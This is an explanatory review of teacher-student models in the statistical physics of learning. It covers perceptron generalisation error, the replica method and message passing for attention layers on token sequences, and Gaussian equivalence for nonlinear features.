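# Teacher-Student Models of Attention: The Statistical Physics of Learning from Token Sequences

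## What is a teacher-student model, and why build one with tokens?

A teacher-student model is a learning problem whose data come from a source of known form. A researcher gives one neural network, the teacher, random weights and uses it to label random inputs. A second network, the student, then fits its own weights to the labelled examples. The researcher knows the teacher's weights, so they can check how close the student's weights are to them after n examples, and in many cases can calculate the student's error on new inputs without running an experiment. Thériault (2026), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, compares this approach to learning about bridges from a model made of ice cream sticks.

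We can use such a model to determine whether the examples contain enough information to recover the hidden weights and, separately, whether any algorithm can recover them in a reasonable time. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015) place these two questions at the centre of the field in *Statistical physics of inference*.

Large language models use the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its central operation is attention. In recent years physicists and statisticians have built teacher-student models of attention, whose inputs are sequences of vectors called tokens. Most of the concepts in these models come from a much older and simpler network.

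### The perceptron

The perceptron has a single output. It multiplies d input numbers by d weights, adds the products and returns the sign of the sum:

y = sign( w·x / √d )

Dividing by √d keeps the sum at a moderate size however large d becomes. *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) analyses a version in which the entries of the teacher's weight vector w⋆ and of every input are independent Gaussian random numbers. The teacher labels n inputs with +1 or −1, and the student learns its own weight vector w from these examples. The student's generalisation error is the probability that it disagrees with the teacher on a new input.

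A geometric argument, which also appears in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), turns this probability into an angle. The two labels depend on x only through w·x and w⋆·x, so only the projection of x onto the plane through w and w⋆ matters. A Gaussian input has no preferred direction in that plane. Each weight vector cuts the plane into a positive and a negative half, and the two cuts disagree in two wedges, each as wide as the angle θ between the vectors. The error is therefore 2θ/2π, or

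error = arccos(R) / π

where R, the cosine of θ, is the overlap between student and teacher. At R = 0 the student is right half the time, like a coin toss. At R = 0.9 it errs on 14.4% of inputs and at R = 0.99 on 4.5%.

The problem of finding d unknown weights thus reduces to one number, R. Physicists call such a number an order parameter, by analogy with quantities such as magnetisation that summarise the state of a material with many particles. We then need to find how R grows with the amount of data, for which the natural measure is the sample complexity α = n/d, the number of examples per weight.

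### Where the setting comes from

The calculation grew out of work on memory. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield proposed a network that stores patterns as stable states, and it could hold about 0.14 random patterns per neuron. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida asked how many patterns a network could store with the best possible choice of weights. Their idea was to measure the volume of all weight vectors that reproduce a given list of random labels (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023, *Neural networks*). Each new label shrinks this volume, which reaches zero at two labels per weight for perceptrons with continuous weights and at about 0.83 for perceptrons whose weights can only be +1 or −1.

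Random labels contain no rule to learn. Gardner and Derrida then replaced them with labels generated by a second perceptron, the teacher. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) credit this step as the start of the teacher-student setting in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. The teacher's weights always fit the labels, so the volume of weight vectors that fit can no longer vanish for lack of a solution. The interesting quantity becomes the distance from the teacher to the other weight vectors that fit equally well.

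Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that when weights are restricted to ±1, the error can fall abruptly to zero at a finite number of examples per weight, α. With continuous weights, the error instead decays smoothly, as the inverse of the number of examples. The jump cannot occur below α = 1, because the teacher's weights carry d bits and each label carries at most one. The 1990 calculation, which used the heuristic replica method, put the jump at α ≈ 1.249. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, soon proved that a transition exists, but their proof guarantees perfect generalization only above α = 2.0821. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, extended the theory to rules that the student's architecture cannot reproduce.

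The value 1.249 was not proved until Barbier and colleagues established the replica formulas for a broad class of single-layer teachers. They also showed that approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm, reaches zero error only from α ≈ 1.493. Between the two values, the data determine the teacher completely, but no known efficient algorithm finds it. Gaps like this are the reason to treat Zdeborová and Krzakala's two questions separately.

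### Bayes-optimal students and trained students

The word "student" covers two different things in this literature. The Bayes-optimal student is a benchmark. It assumes a statistician who knows the form of the teacher and the distribution of its weights but not the weights themselves. Bayes' rule gives every candidate w a probability:

P(w | data) ∝ P(w) × P(y₁ | w, x₁) × … × P(yₙ | w, xₙ)

For a noiseless perceptron, each factor after the first is 1 if w reproduces the label and 0 otherwise, so the remaining weight vectors form the set whose volume Gardner measured. The statistician then predicts the label that the larger share of these vectors would give or, if the output is a number, the average of their predictions. No method can have a lower expected error from the same data.

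This benchmark is also easier to calculate than it looks, because the hidden w⋆ behaves statistically like one more random draw from P(w | data) when the statistician's assumptions are correct. The overlap between two random draws then has the same expected value as the overlap between a draw and the teacher, so only one of them has to be calculated. Zdeborová and Krzakala derive this identity, the Nishimori condition, in a few lines. It generally fails if the statistician has the wrong prior or noise level.

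Practitioners instead use empirical risk minimisation (ERM), choosing the w that minimises a training loss plus a penalty λ|w|²/2 on the size of the weights. Aubin and colleagues proved a formula for the resulting error for any convex loss, meaning one without false minima, and compared several losses with the Bayes-optimal error. At large α the Bayes-optimal error falls as 0.4417/α. The max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap, comes close with 0.500/α. The error of ridge regression, which fits the ±1 labels by least squares, falls more slowly, as 0.2405/√α. With 100 examples per weight, these formulas give errors of roughly 0.4%, 0.5% and 2.4%. The error of logistic regression with the best λ stayed within about 10⁻⁵ of the Bayes-optimal error.

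For the perceptron, ordinary training can be almost perfect with a well-chosen loss. This may not hold for attention, because the training loss of an attention layer is not convex. The proof of the ERM formula therefore does not apply, and the student may end up in a minimum that is not the lowest.

### Why the error stops fluctuating

When d is small, two students trained on different random training sets end up with different errors. The differences disappear as d grows because the overlap is an average over d products, one for each weight. If the products were independent, the overlap's fluctuations would shrink like 1/√d, or by a factor of 100 at d = 10,000. Training makes the weights depend on one another, so a proof has to show separately that the overlap still converges to a single value. The overlaps determine the error because, on a fresh Gaussian input, the sums w·x/√d and w⋆·x/√d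 are jointly Gaussian, with variances and correlation set by the overlaps.

The limit is interesting only if n grows in proportion to d. With far fewer examples the student does no better than guessing, and with far more the error goes to zero, at least for the noiseless perceptron. Fixing n/d at different values gives the whole learning curve between these extremes.

Convergence to the infinite-d limit is quick. Aubin and colleagues ran simulations at d = 1,000, averaged over 20 training sets, and their error bars were too small to see. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, trained a small attention layer 30 times at each of ten values of d between 10 and 500, with n/d fixed at 1.5. The measured overlaps clustered more tightly around fixed values as d grew.

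### Tokens and the attention layer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of V entries. A table assigns each entry a vector of d numbers, its embedding. A text of L tokens becomes an L × d matrix X with one row per token. Attention does not use the order of the rows, so the model adds a matrix P of the same shape, whose row a depends only on the position a. The rows of P are called positional encodings.

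The layer then multiplies each row of X + P by three weight matrices. The products with W_Q, W_K and W_V are the token's query, key and value; queries and keys have r entries each, and r is the width of the layer. The dot product of token a's query with token b's key gives a score for the pair. Softmax turns the L scores z₁, …, z_L in each row into positive shares that add up to one, by replacing z_b with exp(z_b) divided by the sum of all the exponentials in the row. Token a's new vector is the average of all the values, weighted by these shares:

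f(X) = softmax( (X+P) W_Q W_Kᵀ (X+P)ᵀ / √r ) (X+P) W_V

Theorists usually simplify this. Cui and colleagues set W_V to the identity matrix and use one matrix W for both queries and keys, which makes the attention "tied":

f(X) = softmax( (X+P) W Wᵀ (X+P)ᵀ / d ) (X+P)

Tying makes the model somewhat less general, because the score of a with b now equals the score of b with a. It is mainly a convenience, and Cui and colleagues also work out the untied case.

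A small example with two tokens in two dimensions, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 2), shows the mixing. There are no positional encodings, and W has width 1 with entries 1 and 1. The products of the tokens with W are 1 and 2. The scores are the pairwise products of these numbers divided by d = 2, so the first token scores 0.5 with itself and 1 with the second, and the second scores 1 with the first and 2 with itself. Softmax gives the first token shares of 0.38 and 0.62, and its new vector is 0.38·(1, 0) + 0.62·(0, 2) = (0.38, 1.24). The second token has shares 0.27 and 0.73 and becomes (0.27, 1.46). Each new vector contains part of the other token, in proportions that depend on both tokens.

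Without positional encodings, swapping the two tokens only swaps their outputs. Adding positional encodings, (0.5, 0.5) in the first position and (−0.5, −0.5) in the second, makes the mixing depend on order, even with the same tokens and weights. The token (0, 2) attends to itself with a share of 0.38 in the original order, where it comes second, and 0.99 in the reversed order, where it comes first.

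### What a flat input leaves out

The attention layer applies the same W at every position, so it has dr weights regardless of the text's length. One could instead join the L rows of X into a single vector of Ld numbers and feed it to a perceptron. The perceptron would have a separate weight vector for each position, so what it learned about a word in third place would not help when the word appeared in seventh place.

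A flat vector can hold the information in a sequence, but flattening can still make learning harder. In *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025) rewrite their attention networks as functions of the flattened sequence, with a large weight matrix that has L identical copies of W along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They use this to extend older theorems to sequences. But the rewriting only helps a student that has this constraint built in, because one that treats all the entries as free has to learn from data that the copies are identical.

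The perceptron adds up one contribution per token, and no token's contribution depends on the others. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Max eats chocolate", where "Max" has a meaning as a word, but its role as subject emerges from a comparison with the other words. Attention scores are comparisons of this kind, with the form x_a·S·x_b, where x_a and x_b are two tokens and S is a learned matrix. In the tied layer, S is WWᵀ up to a constant.

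A flat perceptron also cannot separate order from content, because each of its weights belongs to one feature at one position, but sequence models can. Cui and colleagues compare their attention layer with a linear layer that multiplies X by a trainable L×L matrix. That matrix mixes tokens by position alone, while attention without positional encodings mixes them by content alone. With positional encodings, a single attention layer can do either, and theory can address which one it learns.

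The inputs in these models are very simple. Cui, Troiani and Boncoraglio, each with colleagues, draw the tokens of their main models as independent Gaussian vectors, so the words of a "sentence" are statistically independent. Relations between tokens enter only through the teacher's labels.

### Four ways to grow

A perceptron has one size, d, but an attention model has several, so the theorist must decide which of them go to infinity and how fast the number of examples grows with them. Schwarze and Hertz (1993) faced this problem early in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, which studies networks whose many hidden units vote on the output. When the number of examples was proportional to the number of inputs, the error levelled off at a nonzero value. It dropped abruptly only when the number of examples was proportional to the number of weights.

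In attention, too, the number of examples n must grow in proportion to the number of weights. A tied layer of finite width r has dr weights, so n must be of order d. If r grows in proportion to d, as it does in practical transformers, there are about d² weights and n must be of order d². *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu and colleagues, 2024) also requires n of order d², for attention without the softmax. There, the model must solve a new task from worked examples in the sequence, without any change to its weights. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (Bocchi, Negri and colleagues, 2026) drops weight sharing and gives each position its own d×d matrix. This makes Ld² weights in total, so at fixed d the number of examples must grow with L.

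None of these limits matches a real language model in every respect. Bocchi and colleagues estimate that trained models have sequences of 10⁵ to 10⁶ tokens, embeddings of 10³ to 10⁴ dimensions and vocabularies of 10⁴ to 10⁵ entries. The sequence length L is therefore larger than the embedding dimension d, whereas in a limit with finite L and infinite d it is much smaller. The assumption of finite r is mainly technical, as Cui and colleagues say of their own model, although engineers do use low-rank weights to compress and fine-tune networks.

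| Finite sizes | Sizes that grow together | Sample complexity α | What the limit is meant to capture | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and r | n of order d | n/d | Narrow attention, in one layer or several: what a layer learns first, and how much data each mechanism or layer needs | Cui and colleagues; Troiani and colleagues |
| L | r of order d, n of order d² | n/d² | Attention with queries and keys about as wide as the embeddings, as in practical transformers | Boncoraglio and colleagues |
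| None of L, d and n | L (the context length) of order d, n of order d² | n/d² | In-context learning, where the number of worked examples in the input is comparable to the number of unknowns in the task | Lu and colleagues |
| d and V | n of order L | n/L | Prediction of a token from a long text, with a fixed vocabulary whose geometry affects learning | Bocchi and colleagues |

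## How does the replica method solve a model with token inputs?

The replica method is simplest for narrow attention, where the sequence length L and the width r stay finite while d and n grow in proportion. As with the perceptron, the teacher's weights then affect each label only through a few numbers. A small matrix of overlaps replaces the perceptron's single overlap R.

### The sequence multi-index model

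In a sequence multi-index model, the target depends on each token only through a few projections, and the projections are the same for every token:

y = g( X W⋆ / √d )

X is the L × d matrix with one token per row, and W⋆ is the teacher's d × r weight matrix. In the L × r matrix H = XW⋆/√d, the entry in row a and column p is the projection of token a onto the p-th column of W⋆. The function g is known to the student and can combine the entries of H in any way to give a number or a matrix. When L = 1, this is the ordinary multi-index model, which describes a narrow two-layer network. If r = 1 as well and g is the sign function, it is the perceptron.

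A tied attention layer without positional encodings belongs to this class. Its scores are the entries of HHᵀ, so its matrix of attention shares, A = softmax(HHᵀ), is a function of H. The layer's output AX is not, because X has d columns. However, Cui (2024), in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks*, a review of these models, shows that the squared error of a student depends only on the projections when d is large. If A⋆ is the teacher's attention matrix and A the student's, the squared error divided by d is

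Tr[ (A⋆ − A) (XXᵀ/d) (A⋆ − A)ᵀ ]

Independent Gaussian tokens are nearly orthogonal in high dimension, so XXᵀ/d tends to the identity matrix. This leaves the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A⋆ and A. Troiani and colleagues show that attention with untied weights, several heads or several layers also fits the definition if W⋆ has more columns.

### Flattening the sequence

The step that makes the model solvable is the flattening described earlier, with L copies of W⋆ on the diagonal of one large matrix:

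(x₁, x₂, …, x_L) · diag(W⋆, W⋆, …, W⋆) = (x₁W⋆, x₂W⋆, …, x_LW⋆)

In the earlier example, the tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 2) and the weights are (1, 1). The flat vector is (1, 0, 0, 2), and the two columns of the large matrix are (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The products of the flat vector with these columns are 1 and 2, as before. The sequence model is therefore an ordinary multi-index model with Ld inputs and Lr projections.

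The product of a student's and a teacher's block-diagonal matrices is also block-diagonal, with L copies of the same r × r matrix. That matrix is WᵀW⋆, up to a factor 1/d. A single r × r overlap matrix Q therefore describes how closely the student matches the teacher, for any sequence length L.

### The replica calculation, step by step

Consider the Bayes-optimal student. The teacher's weights and the inputs are all independent standard Gaussian numbers.

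**The partition function.** The normalising constant in Bayes' rule is

Z = ∫ dW P(W) ∏_μ δ( y_μ − g(X_μW/√d) )

where μ runs over the n training sequences. The δ factors remove every candidate that fails to reproduce a label, so Z is the analogue of Gardner's volume. It shrinks exponentially as data accumulate, and a few unusual data sets can dominate its average. Physicists therefore calculate the average of its logarithm per dimension, the free entropy φ = E[log Z]/d.

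**The copies.** Averaging a logarithm over random data is hard, while averaging a power is easier. The replica method exploits the identity

E[log Z] = lim_{s→0} ( E[Zˢ] − 1 ) / s

For a whole number s, Zˢ is the partition function of s students, called replicas, that fit the same data independently. The teacher has the same weight distribution as the students and also fits every label, so it counts as replica 0. This gives s + 1 replicas, W₀ to W_s, that must all give the same output on every sequence.

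**The Gaussian projections.** Hold the copies fixed and average over the inputs. The tables H_a = XW_a/√d are jointly Gaussian, because each entry is a weighted sum of Gaussian numbers. Rows that belong to different tokens are independent. Within a row, the covariance between copies a and b is the r × r matrix

Q_ab = W_aᵀW_b / d

The probability that all copies agree on a random sequence depends on the (s + 1)dr weights only through the overlap matrix.

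**The split.** The average can now be written as an integral over overlaps instead of weights:

E[Zˢ] = ∫ dQ (weight term) × (data term)ⁿ

The weight term measures how many sets of weight matrices have the given overlaps. For Gaussian weights it is exp[(d/2) log det 𝒬], where 𝒬 is the large matrix that contains every Q_ab. The data term is the probability that the copies agree on one sequence, raised to the power n because the sequences are independent. Since n = αd, both terms are exponential in d. At large d, the overlaps that maximize the exponent therefore dominate the integral, so we can evaluate it at those overlaps using the saddle-point approximation.

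**The replica-symmetric assumption.** So far s is a whole number, yet the identity needs s to approach zero. To get there, one assumes that any two different copies have the same overlap matrix Q. The determinant then becomes det(I − Q)ˢ · det(I + sQ), a formula that makes sense for any s. In the Bayes-optimal case the assumption is natural, as the teacher is just one more copy. Letting s go to zero gives

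φ = max_Q { ½ [ log det(I − Q) + Tr Q ] + α E[ log p(y | ω) ] }

Here ω is the part of the projections that a statistician with overlap Q already knows, and p(y | ω) is the probability density of the label given ω. The true table is H = ω + noise, where each row of ω has covariance Q and each row of the noise has covariance V = I − Q. The first term is zero at Q = 0 and falls to −∞ as Q approaches I, because very few weight matrices lie close to the teacher. The data term grows with Q, and α sets its weight.

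**The saddle-point equations.** Setting the derivative to zero gives two equations:

Q̂ = α E[ GᵀG ]  and  Q = Q̂ (I + Q̂)⁻¹

with

G(y, ω, V) = ( E[H | y, ω] − ω ) V⁻¹

G is the change in the statistician's expected projections after seeing the label, divided by the uncertainty V. Q̂ adds up these changes over all tokens and sequences, and the second equation converts Q̂ into an overlap. One can solve the two equations numerically by starting from some Q and iterating.

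**The error.** The Bayes-optimal prediction is the average of g over the remaining candidates. Its expected squared error on a new sequence is

error = E‖g(H)‖² − E⟨g(H), g(H′)⟩

where H and H′ are two Gaussian tables whose rows have unit variances and cross-covariance Q. This is the analogue of the formula arccos(R)/π for the perceptron. A problem with dr unknown weights has become one with the entries of an r × r matrix.

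### Message passing and state evolution

The replica formula gives the error of a student that averages over all candidate weights, which is infeasible to compute at large d. Approximate message passing (AMP) is a practical algorithm for estimating the same average. It starts from belief propagation, where each training sequence and each row of W exchange messages about the likely value of that row, on the order of d² messages in total. The messages that one row sends to different sequences are almost equal, so AMP keeps only one estimate per row and a small correction.

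Each round has four steps:

1. Predict the projections of every sequence from the current estimate Ŵ: ω_μ = X_μŴ/√d − G_μV, with G_μ from the previous round.
2. Compare the prediction with the label: G_μ = G(y_μ, ω_μ, V).
3. Sum the corrections over tokens and sequences: B = Σ_μ X_μᵀG_μ/√d + ŴA, where the r × r matrix A measures how strongly G reacts to changes in ω.
4. Update the estimate and its uncertainty: Ŵ = B(I + A)⁻¹ and V = (I + A)⁻¹.

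Physicists call the subtraction in the first step the Onsager term. The current Ŵ already contains the effect of sequence μ from the previous round, and without the subtraction the algorithm would count that effect as new evidence. Weight sharing enters in the third step, where all L tokens of a sequence contribute to the same Ŵ.

With the Onsager term in place, ω_μ behaves like a Gaussian table whose statistics depend only on the current overlap Q_t between Ŵ and the teacher. The overlap therefore follows a recursion of its own, called state evolution:

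Q_{t+1} = Q̂_t (I + Q̂_t)⁻¹,  with  Q̂_t = α E[GᵀG] evaluated at Q_t

These are the saddle-point equations with a time index. Every point to which AMP converges is a stationary point of the function in the replica formula.

### A threshold by hand

Suppose each token has a single projection, so that h = Xw⋆/√d is a list of L numbers, and the label is y = hhᵀ. The entries of y are the scores of a tied attention layer of width 1, without the softmax. How many sequences does AMP need before it learns anything about w⋆?

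The diagonal of y gives the size of each entry of h, and the other entries give their relative signs. The label therefore fixes h up to one overall sign. A statistician who expects ω with uncertainty v = 1 − q weighs the two candidates h and −h by their distance from ω, and the resulting estimate is h·tanh(h·ω/v). Hence

G = [ h tanh(h·ω/v) − ω ] / v

If ω is zero, the two signs are equally likely and G is zero. Zero overlap therefore solves the equations at any α, and AMP stays there unless it is given extra information. The same is true of every model whose output stays the same when all the weights change sign, including tied attention. Troiani and colleagues therefore give the algorithm a very noisy copy of the teacher's weights. The weak recovery threshold is the α above which AMP reaches an overlap that stays above zero, however weak the signal in that copy is.

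For small q, tanh(z) is close to z and v is close to 1, so that

G ≈ (hhᵀ − I) ω

The entries of ω have variance q and are nearly independent of h. The average of |G|² is therefore q times the average sum of squares of the entries of hhᵀ − I. Each of the L diagonal entries, h_a² − 1, has mean square 2, since a standard Gaussian has fourth moment 3. Each of the L(L − 1) off-diagonal entries, h_a h_b, has mean square 1. The sum is 2L + L(L − 1) = L(L + 1), and state evolution becomes

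q_{t+1} ≈ α L(L + 1) q_t

The hint grows if α L(L + 1) exceeds 1 and dies out otherwise. The weak recovery threshold is

α = n/d = 1 / ( L(L + 1) )

| Tokens L | Threshold n/d | Sequences needed at d = 1,000 | Distinct scores in those sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 167 | 501 |
| 3 | 1/12 | 84 | 504 |

The pattern follows from the last column. A symmetric L × L matrix has L(L + 1)/2 distinct entries, so the threshold always corresponds to one observed score for every two unknown weights. Longer sequences are more informative because the number of token pairs grows faster than the number of tokens.

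The error formula gives L(L + 1)(1 − q²) for this model. Without data, the best guess is the identity matrix, with error L(L + 1), and the threshold is exactly the reciprocal of that error.

The general threshold of Troiani and colleagues for r = 1 has the same form:

1/α = Σ_{a,b} E[ ( E[h_a h_b | y] − δ_ab )² ]

where δ_ab is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise. What matters is how much one can infer from the label about products of projections. For r greater than 1, the right-hand side becomes the largest factor by which a certain linear map can stretch a small overlap matrix.

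The formula also covers the softmax. In row a of softmax(hhᵀ), the log-ratio of entries b and c is h_a(h_b − h_c). For L ≥ 2, these log-ratios again determine h up to one overall sign, as Troiani and colleagues work out for L = 2. The threshold is therefore the same with or without the softmax if the student sees the attention matrix. At L = 1 the softmax always returns 1, so the student can learn nothing from it.

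### When fast algorithms fall behind

Weak recovery guarantees only some overlap with the teacher. The best achievable overlap at a given α is at the highest peak of the function maximised in the formula for φ, and this function can have several peaks. AMP starts from almost no overlap, and under state evolution the overlap rises until it reaches the first stationary point. If a higher peak lies beyond that point, there is a gap between the statistical and algorithmic limits at that α, as in the perceptron with ±1 weights from the previous section.

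The model y = hhᵀ has such a gap at L = 1. Each sequence provides L linear equations for the weights, up to a sign, so the data leave only w⋆ and −w⋆ as candidates once nL exceeds d, that is for α > 1/L. To see whether AMP finds them, let m be the remaining squared error in h after the statistician has seen the label. The saddle-point equations then reduce to

α (L − m/v) = 1 − v

and v = 0 means perfect recovery. With L = 1, the sign of h is in doubt only when |h| is about √v or smaller. This has a probability of order √v and costs a squared error of order v, so m/v is about c√v for some constant c. The equation α(1 − c√v) = 1 − v then has a solution at a small positive v whenever α lies slightly above 1. AMP gets no further than this solution, although the labels already determine the teacher.

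With two tokens, the sign is in doubt only when both entries of h are small at once. This is much rarer than one entry being small, so m/v shrinks like v instead of √v, and the imperfect solution close to v = 0 disappears.

In more complicated models, one can test for a gap by running AMP twice, once with a faint hint and once with a strong one. If both runs end at the same overlap, there is probably no higher peak that AMP did not reach. Troiani and colleagues use this test for attention networks.

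How much a gap matters depends on whether another fast algorithm could do better than AMP. For these problems, Troiani and colleagues cite a theorem that no first-order method, including gradient descent, can do so. The claim that AMP is also the best of all polynomial-time algorithms is a conjecture.

### What is proved for the Bayes-optimal student

The replica calculation is not a proof, because a formula derived for whole numbers s may not remain valid as s goes to zero. Troiani and colleagues confirm its result by adapting the proofs that Barbier, Aubin and others gave of the corresponding formulas for single-layer and narrow two-layer teachers. Those proofs gradually deform the real problem into a simpler one, in which the statistician observes each weight and each projection separately through noise, and show that the free entropy changes by a known amount along the way. Flattening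 the sequence lets the same argument apply to the token model, with one step changed.

The theorem assumes independent Gaussian inputs and weights, a bounded and twice differentiable g, and a small amount of label noise, which is then taken to zero. The error formula also requires a unique maximising Q. The worked example falls just outside these conditions because hhᵀ is unbounded. Troiani and colleagues expect that a more careful proof could relax these conditions.

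The recursion for AMP also has a proof for any fixed number of rounds. Flattening complicates the proof because AMP must keep L copies of its estimate equal, so it has to combine information across the blocks of the large matrix. Troiani and colleagues use an existing theorem that allows such combinations. The weak recovery formula follows from the recursion if G is smooth enough.

### Trained students

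For students trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the theory depends more heavily on the replica method. Cui's review does the calculation for the whole class at once. The training loss for each sequence can be any function of the teacher's and student's projections, plus a penalty on the size of the weights. Tokens can have their own means, which act as positional encodings. They can also come from a mixture of clusters, which might represent verbs and adjectives, and the clusters of different tokens in a sentence can be correlated.

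The class also includes models that don't process text. A network that removes noise from images is a model with L = 2, whose "tokens" are the clean image and the noise. A siamese network, which applies the same weights to two inputs to decide whether they match, also has L = 2.

The calculation replaces Bayes' rule with a probability distribution over the weights, proportional to exp(−β × training loss). As β grows, this distribution concentrates on the weights with the lowest loss. The steps are the same as before, with two differences.

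First, the teacher is no longer equivalent to the copies, because a trained student's weights are not drawn from the correct posterior. The theory therefore needs separate quantities for the student's overlap with the teacher, the size of its weights and the spread between copies, instead of one number per pair of projections. If each of the L tokens has its own Gaussian distribution, these quantities are 8L + 2 small vectors and matrices, half of them auxiliary.

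Second, the data term now contains a small optimisation problem for each sequence. For r = 1, it is

min_z { |z − ω|² / (2V) + ℓ(h⋆, z) }

where h⋆ contains the teacher's projections, ℓ is the loss and ω contains the projections that the student would have if it had not trained on this sequence. Training on the sequence moves them to z, which lowers its loss but disturbs the fit to all the others, and V sets the price of the move. The original problem of minimising over dr weights has become one of minimising over Lr numbers, averaged over Gaussian ω and h⋆. When teacher and student have equal widths, this average is an integral over 2Lr variables. That is easy for two tokens and one projection, but demanding for long sequences.

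Three steps of this calculation lack a general proof. The first takes s from whole numbers to zero. The second, which the first requires, applies determinant and inverse formulas to matrices with a fractional number of rows. The third assumes replica symmetry. Cui notes that this assumption is always correct for convex problems. The loss for attention is not convex, so there the assumption needs support from experiments. Cui reproduces comparisons with networks of dimension 700 and 1,000 trained with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent. The theory agrees closely with the measured test errors for both a denoising network and an attention layer.

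The ERM equations can also be interpreted without replicas. Cui derives a version of AMP for the training loss and shows that its state evolution reproduces the saddle-point equations. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the algorithm's fixed points, so a solution of the equations may describe the global minimum, a higher local minimum or a saddle point of the loss. The theory also gives the training loss of each solution, which is enough to rank them but does not determine which one gradient descent reaches.

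If replica symmetry fails, different copies can have different overlaps, and the single-Q solution is no longer reliable. Giorgio Parisi's replica symmetry breaking scheme replaces the single value with a distribution of overlaps. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization under Multi-Index Model* (2026) applies this scheme to ERM for ordinary multi-index models, the case L = 1. The paper sets out the conjectures from physics, proves what a two-stage AMP algorithm can achieve, and establishes a Parisi-type variational formula.

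## When can nonlinear features be replaced by Gaussian ones?

The replica calculation in the previous section relied on projections that are Gaussian because the inputs are Gaussian. With a nonlinear layer between the input and the trained weights, the weights act on outputs that are no longer Gaussian. Gaussian equivalence means that replacing these outputs with Gaussian variables of the same mean and covariance does not change the limiting error or the limiting spectrum (the distribution of a matrix's singular values). It holds for a wide class of models, including randomly initialised attention, but fails in some simple cases.

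### The recipe for a random layer

The simplest setting is a random feature model. Take a Gaussian input x with d entries and p random unit vectors w₁, …, w_p. The j-th feature is σ(w_j·x), where σ is a nonlinear activation function. The w_j stay fixed, and training adjusts only the readout weights v in the prediction Σ_j v_j σ(w_j·x). The equivalent model makes the replacement

σ(w_j·x) → μ₀ + μ₁ w_j·x + μ⋆ ξ_j

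where the ξ_j are independent standard Gaussian numbers, drawn afresh for every input. The three coefficients match the mean of the feature, its correlation with w_j·x and its variance. With G a standard Gaussian number, they are

μ₀ = E[σ(G)],  μ₁ = E[G σ(G)],  μ⋆² = E[σ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁²

For the ReLU function, σ(z) = max(0, z), the mean is μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. The averages of G·σ(G) and σ(G)² are both half the average of G² by symmetry, so μ₁ = 0.5. Then μ⋆² = 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 = 0.091, which gives μ⋆ ≈ 0.301.

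Although the nonlinear part of a feature is a deterministic function of x, it can be treated as independent noise because of how the covariance between features scales with d. The covariance between features j and k is a power series in ρ = w_j·w_k, which is of order 1/√d because the vectors are random. The linear terms form a p × p matrix with entries of order 1/√d and random signs, and when p is proportional to d, its singular values are of order one. The quadratic terms are of order 1/d. Their average only shifts the constant part, and their fluctuations produce singular values of order 1/√d, which vanish as d grows. What remains of the nonlinearity is its variance on the diagonal, as for independent noise.

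The test error now follows from a linear problem. Suppose the target is w⋆·x with |w⋆| = 1. The student's expected squared error in the equivalent model is

error = |w⋆ − μ₁ Σ_j v_j w_j|² + μ₀² (Σ_j v_j)² + μ⋆² |v|²

The nonlinearity adds the last term to the error, because a student that uses a feature also takes in its noise. For example, with ReLU and p = d orthogonal directions w_j, minimising over v gives an error of μ⋆²/(μ₁² + μ⋆²) ≈ 0.27, however much data the student has. A direct calculation gives the same number, because the features are then independent and the squared correlation between G and max(0, G) is 0.73.

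With a finite training set, the student solves a regression with Gaussian inputs of known covariance, μ₁²WWᵀ + μ⋆²I, plus the constant part. The replica method and several rigorous techniques apply to this problem. The equivalence also implies that the student cannot fit any curvature in the target when p and n are proportional to d, because the features then act like a linear function of x plus noise.

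### From hidden manifolds to general features

This method entered the teacher-student literature through attempts to make the inputs more realistic. Images occupy a small part of the space of possible pixel values. For the MNIST handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels, the dimension of that part is estimated at about 14. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues started from this observation in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019). Their hidden manifold model draws a short Gaussian vector of latent coordinates, multiplies it by a feature matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The teacher computes the label from the latent coordinates, and the student receives only the long vector. They showed that the student's projections of the long vector and the teacher's projections of the latent one are jointly Gaussian in the limit, provided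 that the weights are balanced, meaning roughly that no small group of entries dominates the sums. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) analyses the same kind of input.

A central limit theorem applies here because each projection sums many weakly dependent terms. In *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020) proved the equivalence, with explicit error bounds, for inputs from a single-layer generator. They conjectured the same result for deep generators, and their predictions matched simulations with image generators trained on photographs.

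Such a theorem about fixed weights does not cover trained weights, because these depend on the same data that they multiply. *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* (2020) proved that, for random features and convex losses, the training and test errors with trained weights agree with those of the Gaussian model. *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets* (2021) is the most general of these papers. In its Gaussian covariate model, the teacher and student each act on their own Gaussian vector, with any covariance within and between the two vectors. The paper proves the error formula for this model, but relies on numerical experiments and universality arguments to apply it to real data sets with fixed, random or trained feature maps. It includes cases where the real learning curves deviate from the formula.

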